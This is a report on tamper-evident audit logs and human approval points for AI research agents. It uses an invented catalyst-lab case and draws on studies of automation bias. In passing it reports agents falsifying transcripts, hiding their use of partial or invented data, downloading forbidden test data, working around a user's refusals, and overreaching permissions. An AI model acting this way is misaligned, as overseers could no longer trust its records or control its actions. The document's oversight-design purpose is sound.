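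Agents sometimes tamper with the record themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined from a hacking incident. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 115 logs, then asked models and people whether these logs and the originals had been altered. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

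### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain lets a computer detect later edits. The recording software stores a hash with each record, computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is record number *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is its hash, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*<sub>0</sub>. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different output, and finding another input with the same output is meant to be infeasible. Since *h*<sub>3</sub> depends on *h*<sub>2</sub>, which depends on *h*<sub>1</sub>, the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

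The table shows three records from the catalyst run, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column shows the chain recomputed after someone changed record 2 to "drops no rows".

| Record | Contents | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11, agent opens `catalysts.csv`, 200 rows | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:19, `clean.py` drops nine rows | a94b | 03d8 |
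| 3 | 14:41:22, agent requests approval for 12 syntheses | e20f | 5b66 |

If the editor changes only the text of record 2, anyone who recomputes its hash gets 03d8, but the log still contains a94b. If the editor also replaces a94b, record 3's hash no longer matches, because e20f was computed from a94b. Record 1 still verifies because its hash doesn't depend on later records.

An editor with full access can also replace e20f with 5b66, which makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of e20f can then tell that the log has changed, so an outside party should hold the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own log and lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. The outside party needs only the hash's 64 characters and cannot read the log from them. The copy also reveals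 when someone has removed records from the end of the log. Records 1 and 2 alone form a valid chain, but it ends in a94b, which does not match the copy.

An edit made before the next hash is sent out can go undetected. If the harness sends the latest hash on the hour, someone could edit record 2 at 14:50, and the hash sent at 15:00 would match the false version. The catalyst group could instead send a hash every time the agent asks for approval, which would record the state of the log when the chemist made the decision.

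To show who wrote a record, which a hash cannot do, the recording software can sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed exactly that text. An agent that can reach the private key can sign false records, so the key should belong to recording software that the agent does not control.

A trusted timestamp helps to establish that a record existed by a certain time. The harness sends a hash of the record to an outside service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. Nobody can then create a record in December and pass it off as one from October. However, the timestamp doesn't establish when the recorded event happened, or whether it happened at all.

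### What a valid chain leaves open

If a log matches a hash held by an outside party, the records the hash covers haven't changed since that party received it, but they may have been false from the start. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, acknowledges that a stored hash supports a record's existence and integrity but doesn't automatically prove its authorship, authorisation or truth.

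A valid chain may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

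Zhao also proves that no check of the agent's own records can rule out a missing action. Suppose an agent follows every rule and logs everything it does. In a second case, it does the same things plus one forbidden action, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any check that passes the first must also pass the second, even though the agent broke a rule. Signatures don't help, because the missing action has no entry to sign.

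The chain preserves the record of the nine deleted catalysts equally well whether their values were measurement errors or inconvenient results, so an intact chain does not establish that an action was sound.

A second record, written by something outside the harness, can reveal missing and invented entries. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with each harness log, counting ledger entries missing from the log as omissions and entries found only in the log as fabrications. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean logs. This was far better than any of the readers did, though the researchers had made the alterations themselves. The method also depends on traffic passing through the point where the ledger records it.

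In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the record, so a laboratory will usually have to arrange a second one itself. The catalyst group could use the model provider's stored copies of calls, the file server's log and the robot controller's log. If the controller's log shows 13 syntheses and the agent's shows 12, the group has a discrepancy to investigate. The discrepancy will be easier to resolve if the agent has its own login instead of sharing the chemist's.

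Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. If a research group says a person approves every synthesis, one synthesis missing from a complete list of approvals refutes the claim. To support it, the group needs an independent record of every synthesis and a matching approval for each.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format for agent logs. Each record is a JSON object (text arranged as named fields) with 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the previous record's hash. Record 2 of the catalyst run might look like this, with some fields left out:

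```
{
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T14:02:19Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:catalyst-agent",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "run_command",
    "parameters_hash": "5d0c..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:lab-server",
  "prev_hash": "7c1e..."
}
```

The log records the command's arguments only as a hash. For privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so the group would have to keep the nine row numbers in a separate store. If it lost that store, the log would show that a command ran but not which rows it removed. A group using this format therefore has to protect the store as carefully as the log.

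The `record_phase` field records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An approval logged after the robot has started does not show that anyone approved the syntheses beforehand. But the recording software sets this field itself, so a trusted timestamp on the approval, earlier than the start time in the robot's log, would be better evidence. The `recording_component` field identifies what wrote the record. The draft allows agents to log their own actions at its two lowest trust levels and recommends an independent recorder at higher levels.

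Deletion is awkward in this format because the hash covers the whole record. When someone has to erase personal data, a "tombstone" replaces the record but keeps its original hash, and the checking software accepts that the hash no longer matches the contents. Someone could use the same procedure to hide an embarrassing record. *aiAuthZ* avoids the mismatch by computing its hashes from a digest of the contents instead of the contents themselves, so the system can erase the contents without breaking the chain.

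Signing and timestamping records adds little time. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds for each signed record and 50 to 200 milliseconds for each outside timestamp. At one record per model turn, signing would have added about four seconds to the 50-hour AFS project described earlier, and timestamping every record would have added less than seven minutes. The draft does not test whether the format helps auditors catch false or missing entries.

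Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is an individual draft, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, publishes such drafts without endorsing them, and its status page lists no publication stream for this one. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, but Zhao notes that these now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

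The IETF has no finished alternative. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session towards forming a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined the request in July. An existing working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that its minimum fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For now, a laboratory could use Sharif's fields as a checklist and keep its log in plain JSON, which it can convert if a standard appears.

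### Who can write, read, delete and export

An outside hash or a second record offers little protection if one person controls every copy. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore separate the jobs of recording events, storing the records, issuing receipts for them and auditing them. Sharif recommends keeping an append-only copy under the control of someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing it regularly with the copy people use for everyday searches. The catalyst group could divide access like this:

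| Party | Write | Read | Delete | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | A copy of its own history | No | No |
| Recording software | Add new records only | Latest hash only | No | Latest hash only |
| Chemist in charge | Own decisions, through the approval form | Yes | No | On request |
| Data manager outside the group | Deletion notices only | When handling a request | With a second person's consent | Yes |
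| Auditor | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The chemist cannot delete records because the log includes the chemist's own decisions. Each deletion leaves a notice with the reason and the names of the two people who agreed to it. Exports need control because they can expose confidential data and someone could export only the favourable part of a run. An auditor should receive the whole chain and compare its last hash with the copy held externally. Spreadsheet exports are convenient for reading, but they are not the authoritative record in Sharif's format because they can lose optional fields.

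These permissions offer little protection if the chemist also has the server's administrator password. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the people in all the roles collude, or if an outside service refuses to record what happened. In a small laboratory, one person may have to fill most of the roles. The group can still have the harness email the latest hash to a colleague in another department every evening and at every approval request. The administrator could still make the harness record something false, but the colleague's copy of the hash would expose any rewriting of last week's log.

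## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The chemist's approval form is useful only if the group has decided which actions must go through it. An agent that stops for approval too often wastes the chemist's time, and one that never stops can use up reagents or spend weeks on the wrong question before anyone checks. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026), which sets out plans for a federation of research computing providers, lists three critical challenges for autonomous science: compounding errors, reproducibility, and the design and placement of approval points.

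### Four places to stop

A group can require approval for every action, at the boundaries between stages, when someone chooses a hypothesis, or when an AI output is about to trigger laboratory work. In the catalyst case, the options compare like this:

| Approval point | Requests | A mistake the chemist could stop | A mistake the chemist could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | At least 31 | Deleting nine catalysts in step 9 | Reporting the best of four scores, where no single step looks wrong |
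| Stage boundaries | 3 | A plan to test the models on their own training data | A deletion that the stage's summary leaves out |
| Choice of hypothesis | 1 per round | A search for catalysts that would cost too much to make | A bug in the ranking script |
| Laboratory action | 1 | Synthesising compositions unlike any in the spreadsheet | A wrong accuracy figure that leads to no synthesis |

Requiring approval for every action produces many trivial requests. In the X-ray experiments at Brookhaven, Luthra and colleagues noticed that the agent operating the beamline asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly.

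Asking for approval only between stages of the research requires far fewer decisions than asking for it before every action. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes two AI research assistants, Carl and Zochi, whose output human experts must verify after the idea is developed, after the experiments are run and after the work is written up. Another system, Agent Laboratory, lets users give feedback at any stage.

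However, checks at stage boundaries can miss problems that arise between them. When Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and a later version of the AI Scientist, both sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or generated their own, without disclosing this in the paper. A reviewer who read only a summary of the stage would have approved it. *TRACE*, a set of principles for research teams that shares its name with the seismology system mentioned earlier, recommends comparing an output with the data and logic behind it instead of relying on the AI's account of the work.

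*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a framework in which the researcher approves nothing during the run. It is for checking AI results that arrive in bulk, such as the 719 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The researcher states the claims and acceptance conditions before the run. Afterwards, they review how the software interpreted each claim, rule on any mismatches, and confirm the borderline entries in a record of who contributed what.

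The software resolves ambiguous claims by following published default rules, where such a run would normally have to stop and ask. If one reading could be true while another is false, it tests both. In the paper's example, one reading turned out to be provable and the other false. This approach suits mathematics, where testing a second reading takes few resources. Having a robot carry out a synthesis for each reading of an ambiguous instruction would take many more.

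In DiscoveryAgent, a person approves the choice of the next hypothesis between rounds. In one project, an astronomer steered 16 rounds while the system trained 190 model configurations, about 12 for each choice the astronomer made. The research institute Ai2 found a similar need for expert direction when its AutoDiscovery system worked with researchers at Providence, a US health system. Some hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers contributed their own knowledge. Approval between rounds does not cover what agents do within a round, which is when DiscoveryAgent downloaded the forbidden test data.

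The fourth option is to require approval before a digital output has a physical effect. The catalyst agent can rank compositions without approval because ranking uses no reagents, but the robot waits for the chemist's approval before synthesizing them. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, adds that people should check high-consequence actions against measurements the agent does not control, because an agent can reason soundly from mistaken beliefs about the world. Before approving the syntheses, for example, the chemist could compare the robot's actual reagent levels with the amounts the agent assumes.

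Approving an experiment does not guarantee that the agent will interpret the results correctly. The roadmap describes an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis found that many were ordered versions of known disordered phases, and that the automated analysis of their structures fell below the standard a human expert would accept. A chemist could reasonably have approved every synthesis, so the group needed another approval point before it announced the results.

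### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide whether an action needs approval. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices if it is, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the group pays *c* and suffers the loss only when the reviewer misses the mistake, for a total of *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The review is therefore worth its cost when

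*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The numbers below are invented. Suppose the agent asks the chemist for approval to read a file in its own project folder. There is a 1% chance it has picked the wrong file, which would waste $2 of computing, and the chemist would catch the mistake half the time. The review takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 at the chemist's rate of $60 an hour. On average, it saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 = $0.01, a fiftieth of its cost.

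The 12 syntheses cost $300 each, or $3,600 in total. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shortlist rests on a mistake that makes the whole batch worthless, and that the chemist would again notice the mistake half the time. An hour's review costs $60 and saves $360 on average (0.2 × 0.5 × $3,600). It would break even if the chemist noticed only one bad batch in twelve.

The type of action alone doesn't determine whether it needs approval. With the same *p* and *q*, reviewing a file read becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $100. The loss could easily exceed that if the file contains patient records, because the group can't take the text back once the agent has sent it to an outside provider.

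Irreversibility raises *L*. The loss is roughly what it takes to undo a mistake if people discover it in time to do so, and otherwise it is everything the mistake destroyed.

| Action | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the spreadsheet, with a saved copy | 0.02 | 0.5 | $5 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Overwrite the only copy | 0.02 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $100 | $0.50 |
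| Make 12 samples from reagents the group can reorder | 0.2 | 0.5 | $3,600 | $360 | $60 |
| Make 12 samples from the last of a rare reagent | 0.2 | 0.5 | $23,600 | $2,360 | $60 |

The first two rows suggest that a group should make an action reversible where it can, instead of asking someone to approve it. An automatic backup costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on a reviewer who may be tired. Fewer laboratory actions can be made reversible. In their paper on *Clarus*, a system for coordinating research agents, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments can consume samples, materials and equipment lifetime, that instruments and samples drift, and that a failed experiment can't always be repeated.

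The group can also reduce the amount at stake. If the robot makes two samples first, only $600 is at risk and the expected saving from a review falls to $60, which equals the cost of the review. The agent could make those two without approval, provided neither is hazardous, and the chemist could then use measurements from them to decide on the other ten.

The cost of a review includes the time people and equipment spend waiting for it. The catalyst agent sent its request at 14:41. If the chemist doesn't answer until 8:41 the next morning and an idle robot costs $20 an hour, the 18-hour wait adds $360 to the cost of the review. That brings the total to $420, which is more than the $360 the review is expected to save. Before dropping the approval, the group should see whether the request could arrive earlier or the robot could do other work overnight.

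Reviewers also sometimes refuse good actions. If they refuse a fraction *f* of them and each refusal costs *D*, the condition becomes *p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*. With *f* at 10% and *D* at $500, the right-hand side for the syntheses rises from $60 to $100, which is still less than the left-hand side, so review remains worthwhile.

The main weakness of the rule is that nobody knows *p* for a new agent, and *q* falls as requests pile up. Because the inputs are guesses, the rule is most useful when the two sides differ by a factor of ten or more, as they do for an ordinary file read. The rule also counts only the losses that a review prevents, although a person may improve a project even when the agent's own choice would have been acceptable.

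### What one scientist's direction added

Queen and colleagues compared a version of DiscoveryAgent that chose its own hypotheses with a version in which a machine-learning scientist experienced in protein modelling chose them. The task was to predict how mutations change a protein's function, and the test data came from 217 assays (sets of laboratory measurements) in ProteinGym, a public benchmark.

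The researchers scored each assay by the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The median was 0.551 for the model steered by the scientist and 0.531 for the unsteered model. The steered model did better on 134 of the 217 assays. If the two models were equally good, a difference this consistent would arise less than once in a thousand comparisons.

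The scientist's contribution appears to have been largely strategic. The scientist directed the system to model the effects of mutations directly, and it trained a model on the measured effects, whereas the autonomous version combined scores from existing pretrained models. A general-purpose coding agent running in a loop without a scientist reached 0.530, so DiscoveryAgent's more elaborate design had no detectable advantage on this task until a person steered it.

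This is weak evidence that human direction helps in general. The statistical test treats the 217 assays as its sample, so it shows that these two finished models differ, but not that steering would help again with another scientist or task. The benchmark is also widely used, so an expert may have known which methods tend to work on it. On the variable-star task, DiscoveryAgent had no steering and still beat a model built on expert-designed features.

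Steering also gives a person more influence than approval does. The scientist could replace a hypothesis with a better one, whereas a chemist who can only accept or refuse the 12 syntheses cannot suggest another composition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about yes-or-no approval, but it does suggest that an approval form should have a field for changes.

### Who decided what at the X-ray beamline

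In the Brookhaven experiments, one scientist and a team of agents divided the decisions. The agents mapped films of tiny rods to find where the rods lay flat and where they stood upright. The scientist set the goals and changed them along the way, and a lead agent turned them into tasks for the other agents.

Luthra and colleagues also used the saved messages to reconstruct who had proposed, decided and corrected what. Language models extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and linked decisions to the code changes that implemented them. A link counted only if it passed two of three model-based checks. A human annotator reviewed samples of the reconstructed chains of events and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, depending on the type of chain and the experiment, so percentages based on these reconstructions are approximate.

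The lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions and the scientist 31–38%. But when someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, the scientist made the decision 51–55% of the time. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text.

Supervising the agents still took a lot of attention. The audit attributes 557 decisions to the scientist over three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, or roughly one every five or six minutes, though many were instructions and choices of method rather than approvals. The agents asked for a "final go" before they changed the running experiment. For the 23 changes that the scientist requested, the median time to the first new measurement was 22 minutes from the request and 12 minutes from the go-ahead. The agents were also writing code between the request and the go-ahead, so the study does not show how long approval itself took.

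Approving an action may be less useful than checking its effect. In one case, the scientist wanted measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that this setting was in place. A request to approve the setting would have looked correct, but the scientist saw on a live plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

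Across the three sessions, the scientist was the first to catch 57 of the 392 errors in the audit (about 15%). This isn't an estimate of *q*, because nobody knows how many errors went uncaught, and the agents caught many errors before the scientist could. The agents also caught some of the scientist's own mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The experiment's main protection against dangerous movements was limits on the motors, and it did not rely on approval for physical safety. The scientist could also disconnect the agents at once by closing the program that linked them to the beamline. Luthra and colleagues recommend accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgement. Their study did not compare this policy with any other, and it covered one scientist, one beamline and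 one agent platform.

### What scientists want to check and control

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. From their answers, Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several participants said they already checked AI answers against the original publications. According to Ai2, researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed.

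People can answer much of this from a good trace after the run, so not all of these wishes justify more approval points. Privacy is different, because a later check can't undo a disclosure. If an agent is going to open interview transcripts or send them to an outside service, someone should set the limits beforehand.

The interviewees did not agree on which uses of AI were acceptable. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some participants welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when reviewing other people's. Which uses are acceptable could also depend on experience, since automating a familiar procedure may save an expert time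 but deprive a trainee of practice.

Ai2 describes the study as exploratory. Ai2 recruited participants from a network built through its earlier survey work, and they discussed both tools they had used and their expectations of more autonomous systems. The interviews are better evidence of the range of scientists' concerns than of how common each one is.

People who have worked with a particular agent may be easier to satisfy. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of AI support for analysing complex scientific data, were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. They also valued seeing a plan before the agent wrote code. One approval of a plan can cover dozens of later actions, but the harness then has to stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

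### Fewer approvals or more

The case for fewer approvals rests on speed and the scarcity of expert time. Beamtime is scarce, and an instrument collects no data while an approval is pending. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* recommends that benchmarks for autonomous laboratories report verification overhead along with discovery rate and accuracy, which would make such delays visible. Queen and colleagues argue that experts should focus on decisions that need domain knowledge and research taste, and leave well-defined analyses to agents.

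Scientists already choose what to check in a similar way when they use chatbots. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The study doesn't show whether they followed up in the right cases, and they may have checked other answers outside the chat.

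A common argument for more approvals is that experts know things they have never written down. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists, who doubted that AI could match this tacit knowledge. Some of their work, such as surgery to implant sensors in rodents' brains, was also too risky to leave to a system that makes mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* agrees that models lack tacit knowledge, but notes that scientists can now put some of it into "skills", reusable instruction files for agents. If the catalyst group knows that one precursor spoils in humid weather, it can write that down once instead of relying on the chemist to remember it at every approval. Approval is still useful for knowledge that nobody has thought to write down.

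Safety is a good reason to require approval for hazardous or irreversible actions, but a person should not be the only protection. If a mixture must never exceed a certain temperature, the robot's controller can enforce the limit every time. People are more useful for dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the limits.

The argument from learning is harder to turn into an approval rule. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that automating routine tasks could erode essential skills and weaken the training of future scientists. One early-career biologist in the Ai2 interviews deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Clicking "approve" on an agent's data cleaning probably teaches a student very little. A student who cleaned the 200 rows themselves and compared the result with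 the agent's would learn more, and might question the nine deletions.

For the catalyst group, these considerations favour requiring approval at a few points. The chemist should choose the question for each round and approve the plan. The agent can then read project files, train models and rank compositions without asking, as long as it works on copies and has no access to confidential data. The request for the syntheses should list every deleted row and all four models' scores, since the chemist can't object to a choice that the request leaves out. The chemist should also approve any claim about the new catalysts before the group publishes it.

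The approval for the syntheses should have limits. In Clarus, a permission to use equipment records which agent may use which resource, for which project and under what constraints. The chemist could similarly authorise the agent to make the 12 listed compositions on this robot until Friday. The agent would not need to ask again before each sample, but it would need new approval for any composition not on the list.

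The group can use its audit trail to adjust these rules. After 50 synthesis requests, it can calculate what share the chemist refused or changed because of a real mistake and compare that with the invented 20%. That share will be too low if the chemist missed some mistakes, so the group should also count approved batches that later turned out to be faulty.

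## Keeping approval a real judgement

The case for reviewing the 12 syntheses rested on the assumption that the chemist would notice a bad batch half the time. An audit trail can't confirm this, because the entry looks the same whether the chemist spent an hour on the request or clicked "approve" without opening it.

### What a meaningful approval requires

Reviewers can make a real judgement only if they understand the action and its consequences, have the time and competence to assess it, and can refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four similar conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and how to reduce it), self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions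 (wanting to reduce the risk). They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible. An approval given without them records the name of someone who was not in a position to answer for the decision.

If the request leaves out the nine deleted catalysts, the chemist lacks epistemic access. If a paper deadline depends on the new samples, the chemist has a reason to approve the request even if the shortlist is poor. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. A small group can hardly avoid it, because the person competent to review the request is usually the person who wants the result.

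Even when an approval form has a "refuse" button, refusing may not control what the agent does. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to agents. After one interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, the agent eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. An approval form should therefore let the reviewer reject either a single action or the whole approach, and the harness has to enforce the choice.

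A reviewer who can refuse requests should sometimes refuse one. If 20% of synthesis requests are faulty and the chemist reviewing them catches half of those, the chemist will refuse about one request in ten. The chance of 50 approvals in a row is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, so such a run would suggest that the agent is better than the group thought or that the chemist has stopped looking. If only 1% of requests were faulty and the chemist still caught half, 50 straight approvals would happen 78% of the time, and the group could learn very little from them.

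Philosophers address the same problem with the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021). An influential account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand it well enough to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

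*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts these conditions to research. Tracking depends on whether scientists can establish that a result or method meets scientific standards, and tracing depends on whether they can understand its behaviour in the terms of their own discipline. On this account, control comes in degrees. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which is about AI-assisted work in ethics, makes the tracing condition more personal by requiring the researcher directing the work to understand what the AI produced and endorse it as their own contribution.

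Approving actions one at a time can satisfy the tracking condition for each action and still miss a larger failure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. The catalyst agent might follow every instruction the chemist gives and still improve activity while neglecting cost, when the group wanted a catalyst that a factory could afford. Each request would look reasonable, so the chemist also has to ask now and then whether the project is still the right one.

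### Automation bias

People tend to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, which is known as automation bias. Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of resulting error, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice. For example, the chemist might agree that the nine catalysts are measurement errors after seeing the agent's label. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a tenth catalyst whose activity is in the wrong units.

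The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions. An approval form that requires one click to approve but a written paragraph to refuse therefore pushes the reviewer towards approving.

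Automation bias is also more likely when the system is good. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to focus elsewhere when a system rarely fails, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". In the catalyst case, suppose a better model cuts the share of faulty shortlists from 20% to 5%, and the chemist, now used to good shortlists, catches one fault in ten instead of one in two. Fewer faulty batches get through than before (4.5% of requests, down from 10%), but almost none of that improvement comes from the review. The review's expected saving on the 12 syntheses drops from $360 to $18, well below its $60 cost.

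People don't always defer to machines, though. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the US Military Academy gave an initial answer and then saw AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The study measured only errors of commission, and asking people to commit to an answer first may have made them less likely to defer to the AI. Still, a research group that trains its reviewers to be suspicious could end up rejecting good work.

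The conditions that produce automation bias are not fully clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that it occurs even when people have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking an output matters as well as divided attention. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task.

### What people approve in practice

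The most direct evidence on agent permissions comes from a preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

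One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and opening private information.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach carried out |
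|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because most of their rules only postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach they saw. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants in the three groups felt about equally in control.

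The 40.3% figure needs some care because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if it did no harm. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, the group's approval rate is 32%. Participants also faced no real consequences and finished the study in about 11 minutes. The comparison of approval rates between groups was exploratory, and the third group saw only the actions that its own rules had sent back. The experiment doesn't explain why that group approved so much.

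Accident reports suggest that many users bypass approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (six reports involved both). A typical uninformative prompt is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

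These reports can't establish how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when an approval prompt prevents an accident. They do show that better reviewers would solve only part of the problem, since by the same analysis the model contributed to the incident in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness contributed in 218.

The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey described similar habits. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver some code, said "I'm not going to read anything". However, 77% said they looked harder at higher-stakes requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate their own care.

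Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This rate on its own doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests may have been fine, but it is a poor guide to what users want. A tool that learns from past clicks could treat hurried approvals as permission to stop asking.

Records of what reviewers did are more informative than what they remember doing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The proposed changes stayed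 about the same size, so the later ones don't appear to have been simpler.

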